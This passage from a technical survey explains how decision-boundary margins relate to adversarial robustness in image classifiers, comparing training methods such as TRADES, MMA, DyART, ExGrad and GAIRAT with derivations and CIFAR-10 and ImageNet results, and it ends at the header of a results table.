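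Later work shows how much the outcome depends on the labels and the architecture. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse gradient descent over a finite number of steps from a small random start, on data with exactly orthogonal clusters. Each neuron learns roughly the average of several cluster centres, which again leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of about √(d/k). When they train the network to identify individual clusters and derive the two-class label from the predicted cluster, the margins rise to order √d. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust solutions for clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU instead of the usual one.

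Smorodinsky and colleagues also study a case in which gradient flow does reach the largest margin. It has two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, at −1 and 1, so the best boundary is at 0 and has a margin of 1. They prove that ordinary gradient descent converges to this boundary only at the 1/ln t rate known from linear models, because the boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights and whose denominator grows as ln t. With initial weights of 2.85 and −0.25, zero biases and a step size of 0.3, their update rules reduce the margin from 1 to about 0.8 in the first hundred steps, and after a million steps it has recovered only to about 0.91. They call this rate prohibitively slow and argue, without proving it, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster. The 9% shortfall is small compared with the gap between 1.4 and 15.8 in the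 earlier example, where the parameters favour the wrong boundary.

Another weakness of cross-entropy is that scaling up the logits lowers the loss on a correctly classified image without moving the boundary. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, tested how far margins grow when the parameters are restrained by weight decay, a penalty on their squared size. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they estimated ℓ2 margins by dividing the logit margin by its local slope. Raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the mean margin on test images from 0.23 to 0.41, but clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 55.8%. Adversarial training with the smaller penalty gave a mean margin of 1.03, so stronger weight decay achieved less than a quarter of the gain from adversarial training.

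### Small margins lie along the directions a network uses

A network should be insensitive to changes that carry no information about the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether trained networks are by restricting the DeepFool attack to chosen directions. Their first dataset had 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, with one direction that determined the label and 99 that contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and measured its margins at 1,000 points. The median ℓ2 margin was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 when the attack could use only the other 99. It was 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace without the informative direction.

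A second dataset could be separated in two ways. Along one direction, the classes had a small gap between them, controlled by a parameter ε (here a feature size, not an attack budget). Along another, they alternated in bands 10 units apart, so a boundary that followed the bands could have a margin of 5. For ε below 0.2, the network's boundary followed the bands. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to a flat boundary through the small gap, which at ε = 1 leaves a margin of at most 1. The network ended up with the smaller margin even though a larger one was possible. Test accuracy was perfect in both cases. The researchers suggest that training tends to join points of the same class into one connected region, by a straight path if possible.

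For real images, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into patterns ranging from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). On MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained, the margins largely reversed. The architecture and training method had not changed, so the data determined which frequencies had small margins.

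On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the original images had similar margins across frequencies. The researchers then kept only the lowest quarter of the frequency components in the training images and retrained the network. Its margins became large in the removed frequencies, while its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 percentage points. The network trained on the original images labelled just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied on the fine patterns that filtering removed. But DeepFool gives only upper bounds on margins, so a large value does not prove that a network ignores a direction completely.

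Adversarial training increased margins at all frequencies, with the largest increases at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used in training had almost no high-frequency content. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small movements of the training inputs can make a network stop using some features. This is one way to enlarge margins, but it can lower clean accuracy if the lost features were informative.

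### What larger margins should gain

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within ε, into two parts. Natural error is the share that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The split follows directly from the definitions. An input that is already wrong needs no perturbation and counts towards robust error at once. An input that is right counts only if some point within ε has a different label, and reaching that point means crossing the boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so:

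$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The RobustBench figures imply a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues, and 6.32% and 19.97% for the top entry. Even for the top entry, about three-quarters of the measured robust error comes from correctly classified images that lie too close to the boundary. Enlarging the margins of these images reduces this error only when the margins exceed ε.

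Neither kind of error is differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues replace them with an upper bound. For two classes and a score f whose sign gives the prediction:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}}\le\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal R_\phi(f)-\mathcal R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb E\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)$$

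Here φ is a loss such as the logistic loss, and R_φ is its average over unperturbed inputs. Asterisks mark the lowest values that any classifier can reach. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into a limit on excess error, and λ is any positive number. The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error, because it averages a loss that is at least 1 for every input counted in that error and at least 0 for every other input. If a correctly classified input is within ε of the boundary, some x′ has a score of zero or the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative and φ is at least 1.

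Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound is essentially tight for some combination of classifier and data distribution, but it may not be tight for a given dataset. When they checked it on the MNIST digits 1 and 3 with λ = 2, the robust error was 0.57% and the bound was about 1.24%, roughly twice as high.

### From the bound to the TRADES loss

The training method based on this bound, TRADES, extends it to many classes. In its usual form it minimises:

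$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed input, and p is the network's vector of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the predictions on the perturbed and unperturbed inputs differ, and is zero when they match. In the 2019 paper, this term is a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus an amount that does not depend on x′. A PGD attack searches for x′ from a slightly noisy copy of x, because the divergence has zero gradient at x. Standard adversarial training applies the true label to the perturbed input and has no separate term for the unperturbed one.

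The coefficient 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, close to 8/255, and a 20-step PGD attack. Subtracting their accuracies gives the two parts of the error:

| 1/λ | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69 | 64.78 | 73.47 |
| 1 | 12.99 | 42.33 | 55.32 |
| 3 | 16.18 | 34.15 | 50.33 |
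| 5 | 18.28 | 31.08 | 49.36 |

Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 5 halves the boundary error and doubles the natural error. The returns diminish. Going from 3 to 5 lowers boundary error by 3.07 points but raises natural error by 2.10, a net gain of less than one point. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error, so a very large coefficient can favour a useless solution. These results are from 2019 and use only the PGD attack, so the true boundary errors may be higher. On MNIST, the same change in the coefficient reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

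The loss is only loosely tied to the bound. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and rely on λ to make up for it. The multi-class version also moves λ outside the loss function. The KL term measures changes in probability whether or not they cross the boundary. With two classes, a fall in the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.46 without changing the predicted label, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the label but gives a divergence of only 0.02.

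The KL term also ignores the true label, so it can use unlabelled images. But if a network misclassifies an image, the term still rewards it for giving the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats this criticism from earlier work.

### Margins on unseen inputs

The decomposition holds for any classifier, however it was trained. It implies that raising margins on new inputs above ε reduces robust error, but not that training with a particular loss will raise them. Zhang and colleagues' bound applies to the whole data distribution, whereas training lowers an approximate loss on a finite sample, using the perturbations that PGD finds.

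Training can enlarge margins much more on training images than on test images. When Liu and Chan penalised the slopes of the logits at MNIST training images, the mean estimated margin rose from 1.11 to 4.41 on training images but only from 1.12 to 2.24 on test images. Even so, test accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 rose from 24.4% to 87.6%. The same kind of penalty produced no such gap on CIFAR-10. Some of the MNIST gap may come from how the margin is estimated. The estimate divides by the slope at each image, and the penalty flattens the network at the training images, so their margins can look larger even if the boundary has moved less than the estimate suggests.

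## Enlarging margins directly

TRADES penalises changes in predicted probabilities, which are only loosely related to distance from the boundary. Other methods include the margin, or an estimate of it, in the training loss. This is difficult because it requires estimating the margin for each image in a batch and computing how that margin changes with the parameters θ.

The methods are easy to compare on a one-dimensional classifier with score wx + b, where w = 2, b = −1, and a positive score means class A. The boundary is at x = 0.5. A class A example at x = 1.5 has a score of 2 and a margin of 1, which is its distance from the boundary.

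### A first-order estimate

The cheapest estimate treats the network as linear around the training image. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, divide the gap between two logits by the slope of that gap, which gives the length of DeepFool's first step. For an image of class y and a wrong class j, their loss is:

$$\max\left\{0,\ \gamma-\frac{f_\theta^{\,y}(x)-f_\theta^{\,j}(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_\theta^{\,y}(x)-\nabla_x f_\theta^{\,j}(x)\|_q}\right\}$$

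Here γ is the target margin, and the ℓq norm is the dual of the norm used to measure distance. An image with an estimated margin above γ adds nothing to the loss, and a correctly classified image with a smaller margin adds the difference between γ and its estimated margin. For a misclassified image the fraction is negative, so the loss is the estimated distance back to the boundary plus γ. Elsayed and colleagues either sum the losses for the wrong classes or take the largest, and they found that including some cross-entropy loss made training faster. On ImageNet they used only the highest-scoring wrong class, because including more classes required more computation without improving the results.

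Replacing x in the formula with the activations of a hidden layer gives an estimated distance in the space of those activations. Networks trained with the loss at every layer did better in all the paper's tests than networks trained with it only at the input. But a large distance at a hidden layer does not guarantee a large margin at the input, because the earlier layers can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the activations.

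The denominator is itself a gradient, so differentiating the loss with respect to θ requires second derivatives. To save memory, Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant during each update and recompute it for the next one. Training then takes about 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

This shortcut changes the direction of the update. In the one-dimensional example, multiplying w and b by 1.1 leaves the boundary at 0.5 and the margin at 1. But the score rises to 2.2, and with the denominator fixed at 2, the estimated margin rises to 1.1. Each update therefore pushes the logits up as well as moving the boundary. Recomputing the slope removes the apparent gain, so an image whose margin is below γ stays below it, and the next update raises the logits again.

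Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that their networks outperformed networks trained with conventional losses under attack by up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. Those tests predate AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues wrote soon afterwards that methods based on first-order estimates had not achieved strong robustness. A 2025 test with AutoAttack, described below, supports their claim.

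### Differentiating through an attack

Running DeepFool for several steps gives a more accurate estimate. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) allows up to six steps per training image and uses the ℓ2 length of the final perturbation as the margin. Each step is a formula in the logits and their gradients, so software can differentiate the whole sequence with respect to θ, including the denominators. In the one-dimensional example, this gives the correct gradient. However, an epoch takes 6 to 14 times as long as in ordinary training and uses 2 to 4 times as much graphics memory.

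Yan and colleagues tested how much the denominators matter with a small fully connected network on MNIST. Its test error without an attack was 1.79% after ordinary training, 1.46% with the margin term but fixed denominators, and 0.90% with the full gradient. Elsayed and colleagues had found almost no difference in accuracy on MNIST in the same comparison, but their convolutional network already had an accuracy of 99.4% with cross-entropy, which left little room for improvement. Both comparisons measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so neither shows how much the denominators matter for robustness.

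The way a loss combines the margins of different images also matters. Yan and colleagues show that maximising the average margin of a linear classifier can produce a bad boundary, because distant inputs count as much as near ones. In their example, two classes form thin vertical strips at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, with one strip higher than the other. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the strips, but maximising the average margin favours a boundary perpendicular to the line between their centres. If that boundary passed through the midpoint between the centres, it would misclassify a sixth of each class.

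One way to enlarge margins is to concentrate on the small ones. A correctly classified image contributes only if its margin is the smallest for its class in the batch and among the smallest fifth overall. Its penalty then falls exponentially as the margin grows. The penalty for a misclassified image rises with its distance from the correct class. On MNIST, maximising the plain average margin gave an error of 2.26%, higher than with no margin term. Adding the exponential penalty reduced the error to 0.94%, and also selecting the smallest margins reduced it to 0.90%.

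On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues' method raised the average estimated margin of each of the six networks tested, by between 43% and 120%, and slightly improved their clean accuracy. For a 56-layer residual network, the margin rose from 0.16 to 0.32 and clean error fell from 5.96% to 5.75%. This seems to compare well with adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy. The margin gains are less certain because they were measured with DeepFool, the attack whose perturbations the networks had been trained to lengthen. A network can lengthen DeepFool's perturbations without moving the nearest part of the boundary. Even if the estimates are accurate, the average margins are below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

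### Training at the nearest boundary point

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, does not differentiate through the search at all. For correctly classified images, it aims to minimise

$$\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x,y)\}$$

where d_θ(x, y) is the margin and d_max is a ceiling above which training leaves an image alone. Misclassified images get an ordinary classification loss instead.

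Ding and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the negative logit margin at the nearest boundary point increases the input's margin, provided the step is small enough. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Before the step, every point closer than the boundary is on the correct side, and the nearest boundary point is exactly at a tie.
2. The step raises the logit margin at that point, so the point moves to the correct side, along with its immediate surroundings.
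3. A small enough step cannot push any other point within the old margin across the boundary, because those points had some logit margin to spare.

The theorem assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique. If two boundary points are equally near, improving the logit margin at one may worsen it at the other. The theorem also considers one image at a time, while in practice each update combines the gradients of a whole batch.

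MMA can therefore use the same kind of update as adversarial training, but with ε set to each image's own margin. The one-dimensional example shows why the choice of ε matters. With ε = 1, the worst perturbed input is the boundary point, 0.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the score at that point changes w to 2.05 and b to −0.9, and the margin grows from 1 to 1.06. With ε = 3.6, the worst perturbed input is −2.1, far past the boundary. A step of the same size changes w to 1.79 and b to −0.9. The score at −2.1 improves from −5.2 to −4.66, but the boundary moves to 0.503 and the margin shrinks to 0.997. Ding and colleagues' theorem on fixed budgets describes this case, in which training raises only an upper bound on the margin.

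Training directly on the logit margin is unstable because its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class has the highest logit. Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong logit with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the wrong logits. The approximation is never below the highest wrong logit and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, or 2.2 for ten classes. The soft boundary, where the approximation equals the true class's logit, lies on the image's side of the true boundary, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin. The true class has a probability of one half on the soft boundary, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss there is half that of the smooth loss, and cross-entropy can replace the smooth loss in the updates.

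For each correctly classified image in a batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run PGD with ε set to the length stored for this image on its previous visit.
2. Keep the direction of the result and use bisection to find where it crosses the soft boundary, searching outwards if PGD failed and inwards if it succeeded.
3. Store the length of the new perturbation.
4. If that length is below d_max, train on the boundary point.

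In the two-dimensional example from the first section, PGD with ε = 0.3 ended at (1.7, 1.3). Bisection shortens this perturbation to the true ℓ∞ margin of 2/7, which becomes ε the next time training uses this point. In a deep network, PGD may not find the shortest direction to the soft boundary, so the length stored as ε can exceed the true distance.

Ding and colleagues also give the clean loss one-third of the weight for correctly classified images. Without the clean loss, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD was less effective at finding boundary points, which weakened the training.

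### What MMA training achieved

In the experiment on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, MMA left 20.4% of them very close to the boundary instead of 37.8%. Standard training with ε = 2.5 raised some margins above 2.5, which suggests that it kept enlarging margins that were already large.

The gain was much smaller in the ℓ∞ tests on new images. Ding and colleagues attacked each network with PGD from ten random starting points and with perturbations made in the same way against 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed. The accuracies below are percentages, and the budgets are in units of 1/255:

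| Training method | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| Standard, ε = 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

MMA beat standard adversarial training with ε = 8 by only 0.71 points at 8/255 but by 6.58 points at 16/255, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training with ε = 16 did better than MMA at large budgets, but its clean accuracy was more than 15 points lower than MMA's. MMA's main advantage was therefore a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness when the attacker's budget was unknown. TRADES beat MMA by 5.74 points at 8/255, and MMA did better only from 16/255 upwards. Ding and colleagues downloaded the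 TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so differences in architecture or settings may explain part of the gap at 8/255.

Another of their experiments supports the theorem on fixed budgets. Standard training with ε = 24 reached only 10.90% clean accuracy, close to guessing among ten classes. When they raised ε gradually from 0 to 24 over the first 50 epochs, the network reached 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255. Starting with a small ε keeps the attack closer to the boundary while the margins are still small.

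None of these robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack on 100 images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but when Xu and colleagues later used AutoAttack, MMA had lower robust accuracy than standard adversarial training at 8/255.

### An exact gradient for the margin

Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient of the margin and use it in dynamics-aware robust training (DyART). Let φ be the logit margin, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to x. Then:

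$$\nabla_\theta\, d_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\varphi_\theta(\hat x)}{\|\nabla_x\varphi_\theta(\hat x)\|_q}$$

The numerator measures how the logit margin at x̂ changes with the parameters. This logit margin was zero, so if it rises, x̂ is now on the correct side and the boundary lies a little further out. The denominator is the rate at which the logit margin falls with distance in that direction, so dividing by it converts the rise in the logit margin into a distance.

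In the one-dimensional example, raising b by 0.1 raises the score everywhere by 0.1. The slope is 2, so the formula predicts the margin will grow by 0.05. The new score, 2x − 0.9, is zero at 0.45, so the margin is indeed 1.05. For a change in w, the numerator is the boundary point, 0.5, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.25. Elsayed and colleagues' fixed denominator would give 0.75, because it uses the training input, 1.5, in place of the boundary point. The exact gradient also predicts no change in the margin when w and b grow in proportion, so it does not reward larger logits.

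For the ℓ2 norm, Ding and colleagues had already derived an equivalent expression under smoothness conditions, but MMA's updates leave out the denominator, which matters when the slope differs between images. If an update raises the logit margin by 0.1 at two boundary points with slopes of 1 and 10, the boundary moves by 0.1 at the first point and 0.01 at the second. MMA gives both points the same weight, whereas the exact gradient gives the first ten times the weight of the second. Xu and colleagues' formula also covers the ℓ∞ norm, which is not differentiable everywhere. If the search finds only a locally nearest boundary point, the formula still describes how that part of the boundary moves.

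Multiplying the gradient by the rate at which θ changes gives the speed of the boundary relative to the image. Xu and colleagues used this speed to find that a step of standard adversarial training moves the boundary closer to some vulnerable images while moving it away from others. They call this problem conflicting dynamics.

DyART tries to reduce the conflict by assigning each margin d a cost:

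$$h(d)=\begin{cases}\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha d}, & d<r_0\\[2pt] 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss falls as the margin d grows, and it falls fastest when the margin is small. The rate at which it falls, e^(−αd), is the image's weight in the update. If one image has twice the weight of another, an update that reduces the more heavily weighted image's margin by 0.01 lowers the total loss only if it increases the other's margin by more than 0.02.

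With the published settings, however, the weights differ by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, where α is 3 and the threshold r₀ is 16/255, the weight falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold. On Tiny-ImageNet, where α is 5 and r₀ is 32/255, it falls to 0.53. The threshold, which excludes images with large margins, and the division by the slope may therefore affect priorities more than the shape of the exponential does.

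Finding x̂ would normally require the gradients of every class, as in the FAB attack. DyART instead searches for the nearest point on a soft boundary:

$$\Phi_\theta(x)=f_\theta^{\,y}(x)-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta f_\theta^{\,j}(x)}=0$$

MMA's soft boundary corresponds to β = 1. DyART uses β = 5, which brings the soft boundary closer to the true one and, for ten classes, reduces the largest gap in the logit margin from 2.2 to 0.44. With the soft boundary, a modified version of FAB needs only one gradient per step, as PGD does. DyART takes 20 steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues used 7 in their original CIFAR-10 training.

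The full loss is the cross-entropy loss on unaltered images plus the average margin term multiplied by a large coefficient λ. Images on the wrong side of the soft boundary have no margin term, so the first ten epochs use ordinary training to get most images onto the correct side.

### What DyART achieved

Xu and colleagues compared one step of DyART with one step of standard adversarial training, using the same batch and the same network, which had previously received only ordinary training. Among images with margins below 4/255, 29.2% lost margin after the standard adversarial training step, compared with 15.3% after the DyART step. In a second network, partly trained with adversarial examples, DyART also reduced the share of small-margin images that lost margin.

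The tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, used AutoAttack and a ResNet-18. DyART had the highest clean accuracy, and the highest robust accuracy at all five perturbation sizes. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 18.02% for DyART, 16.46% for standard adversarial training and 16.76% for TRADES; at 16/255, it was 5.65%, 3.05% and 4.43%, respectively. Clean accuracy was 49.71% for DyART and 48.09% for standard adversarial training.

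DyART's advantage over MART, a method that emphasises misclassified images, was much smaller. MART reached 17.79% at 8/255, 0.23 points behind DyART, and the reported variation of each result was 0.15 to 0.18 points. MART's clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The comparison did not include MMA, so we cannot tell from it how much DyART's exact gradient adds to training at boundary points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DyART's lead over standard training was about 1.5 points.

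### Which component matters

DyART differs from the method of Elsayed and colleagues in several ways. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to separate the effects of these differences by adding parts of DyART to the first-order loss. They trained VGG-16 networks, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and tested them at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To keep the comparison simple, they applied the first-order loss only at the input and only to the highest-scoring wrong class. They also left out the weight averaging and synthetic images that Xu and colleagues had used with DyART.

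The results below are for the networks they selected for robustness to Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE), which is one of AutoAttack's four attacks. "Burn-in" means a period of ordinary training before the margin term begins:

| Training loss | Clean (%) | APGD-CE (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
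| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Under APGD-CE alone, the exponential cost with λ = 1,000 looks far better than DyART, but AutoAttack reverses the ranking. Almost every image that withstood APGD-CE was misclassified under one of the other attacks, and this drop in accuracy from 49.26% to 0.13% is a typical sign of gradient masking. The fixed denominator may be the cause, though the ablation does not test this. It favours larger logits, which can weaken an attack on the cross-entropy loss without affecting the scale-free loss in AutoAttack.

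Replacing the first-order estimate with FAB, which gives more accurate distances, lowered accuracy under APGD-CE and left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. Brooks and colleagues conclude that an accurate gradient of the margin greatly improves robustness, but an accurate estimate of the margin itself does not necessarily improve it. This fits the theory, because the gradient determines which way the boundary moves.

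But they reached this conclusion by elimination. No network combined DyART's distance search, exponential cost and λ = 1,000 with the old gradient, so every other row differs from DyART in something besides the gradient. They first "suspect" that the gradient is the cause of DyART's result, but their discussion and conclusions present this as a finding. The exact gradient alone is also not enough for robustness. A second DyART network, selected for clean accuracy from the same search over training settings, had 84.89% clean accuracy but only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

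Their claim that a stronger penalty on small margins is very beneficial has less support. With λ fixed at 25, switching to the exponential cost slightly reduced accuracy under APGD-CE. A small change is expected when the weights are nearly equal, because Elsayed and colleagues' loss gives every image short of γ the same weight. Accuracy jumped to 49.26% when λ was raised 40-fold to 1,000, but no network used the original loss with that λ. Almost none of the gain remained under AutoAttack.

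The study also has no standard adversarial training baseline, so it shows that DyART does much better than the first-order loss on this network, but not whether it does better than ordinary PGD training. For comparison, the original network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a different architecture, had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.14% clean accuracy.

### Choosing updates by the logit margin

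*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) measures the effect of an update before making it. It uses the logit margin at adversarial examples instead of the distance to the boundary. This avoids searching for a boundary point, but a larger logit margin does not always mean a larger distance.

For each batch, ExGrad computes three gradients of the cross-entropy loss: one on the unaltered images, one on PGD examples, and one on the same PGD examples after shifting the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss. This weight shift is called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which is also a standalone training method.

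ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient, a tenth of the usual length, and records how the logit margin of every PGD example changes. It undoes each step before trying the next. It then chooses three coefficients c for combining the gradients:

$$\max_c\ \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\sigma(b_j+a_j\cdot c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i c_i=1,\ \ \|c\|_2\le R$$

B is the number of images in the batch, b_j is the current logit margin of example j, and a_j lists the changes in that margin from the three trial steps. Both b_j and a_j are scaled by the spread of the example's logits. The logistic function σ gives the most weight to examples with small or negative logit margins. The radius R limits how far the coefficients can depart from equal weights. The problem has three variables and every local optimum is global, so it is quick to solve.

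The coefficients may be negative, and the one for the unaltered images usually was. With R = 0.8, it was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch and soon in nearly all batches. The combined update still tended to reduce the loss on unaltered images, because the two adversarial gradients point partly in the same direction as the gradient for those images.

Ye and colleagues trained three networks per setting. For a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average accuracies in per cent were:

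| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| AWP | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75 | 56.51 | 51.25 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19 | 58.95 | 50.71 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77 | 59.23 | 49.96 |

At R = 0.8, ExGrad beat standard adversarial training by 2.13 points under AutoAttack, but AWP alone accounts for 1.95 of them. The remaining 0.18 points are smaller than the variation between runs. A larger R raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack, widening the gap from 5.3 points to 9.3. This suggests the updates had adapted to the kind of attack used to obtain the logit margins. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the attack.

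The gains were clearer on CIFAR-100. With R = 0.8, ExGrad reached 27.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.78% for AWP and 24.42% for standard adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was about 4 points higher than that of either method. On 100 classes of ImageNet at 4/255, ExGrad reached 45.36% under AutoAttack and standard adversarial training reached 44.81%, a difference of about one standard deviation. ExGrad's clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. For every method, Ye and colleagues chose the training epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. An epoch of ExGrad took 1.72 times as long as one of standard adversarial training.

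## Treating inputs near the boundary differently

ExGrad and DyART change how each training update is built, which takes extra computation. A cheaper approach keeps the PGD examples of standard adversarial training and changes only how much each image counts or how far the attack may move it. Methods of this kind minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_i$$

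where δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack finds for image i. Standard adversarial training sets every weight ωᵢ to 1 and every budget εᵢ to the same ε. MMA training already departs from this by storing a separate budget for each image.

Researchers disagree about how to train on images near the decision boundary. Some give these images more weight because they are the ones on which attacks succeed. Others use smaller perturbations for them or limit margin growth, because fitting full-size perturbations of such images can make the boundary more complicated and lower clean accuracy.

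### Weighting images by how quickly an attack succeeds

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives the most weight to images whose correct label PGD can change to a wrong one in a few steps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, observe that even large networks struggle to fit adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, networks that easily fitted all the unaltered training images could hardly reach zero error on PGD examples within 100 epochs. They argue that if capacity is scarce, training should use it on the images that shape the boundary.

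They also found that a growing number of training images withstand PGD as training goes on. These secure images come to dominate the average loss, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on training images. In their experiments, the accuracy of standard adversarial training under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 51.96% at its best epoch to 46.73% at the last.

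Cross-entropy already gives difficult images a larger loss, but the researchers argue that extra weights are still useful. Adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses, they say, so the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which images matter.

GAIRAT therefore uses a separate measure, κ. Out of K steps of PGD, κ counts those that start from a point the network still classifies correctly. An image that is misclassified before the attack has κ = 0, one that the first step flips has κ = 1, and one that PGD never flips has κ = K. The weight is:

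$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

A larger λ makes the weights more equal. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the values in the main experiments, an image that the first PGD step flips has a weight of 0.9997, about 22,000 times the weight of an image that PGD never flips (0.000045). The weight falls to 0.5 at κ = 5.

Training then divides the weights by their sum over the batch. Suppose the first step flips 40 images in a batch of 100 and no step flips the other 60. Those 60 images together receive about 0.007% of the total weight, so they barely affect the update. The first 60 of the 120 epochs use equal weights because κ means little before the network has learned to classify.

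κ is a crude measure of distance. The training attack takes steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, so a perturbation moving in a constant direction reaches the limit on the fifth step. Values of κ above 5 show that an adversarial example was hard for PGD to find, not that the boundary was farther away. Images with margins of 9/255 and 30/255 both have κ = 10, because both margins exceed the budget.

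The first results, from 2020, looked strong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and reported median accuracies. In the table below, PGD+ is a stronger attack with 40 steps from each of five random starting points. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) shortens perturbations instead of changing weights, and GAIR-FAT combines it with GAIRAT's weights. The first three columns of figures come from each run's best epoch, chosen by accuracy under 20-step PGD:

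| Training method | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | PGD+ (%) | 20-step PGD, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
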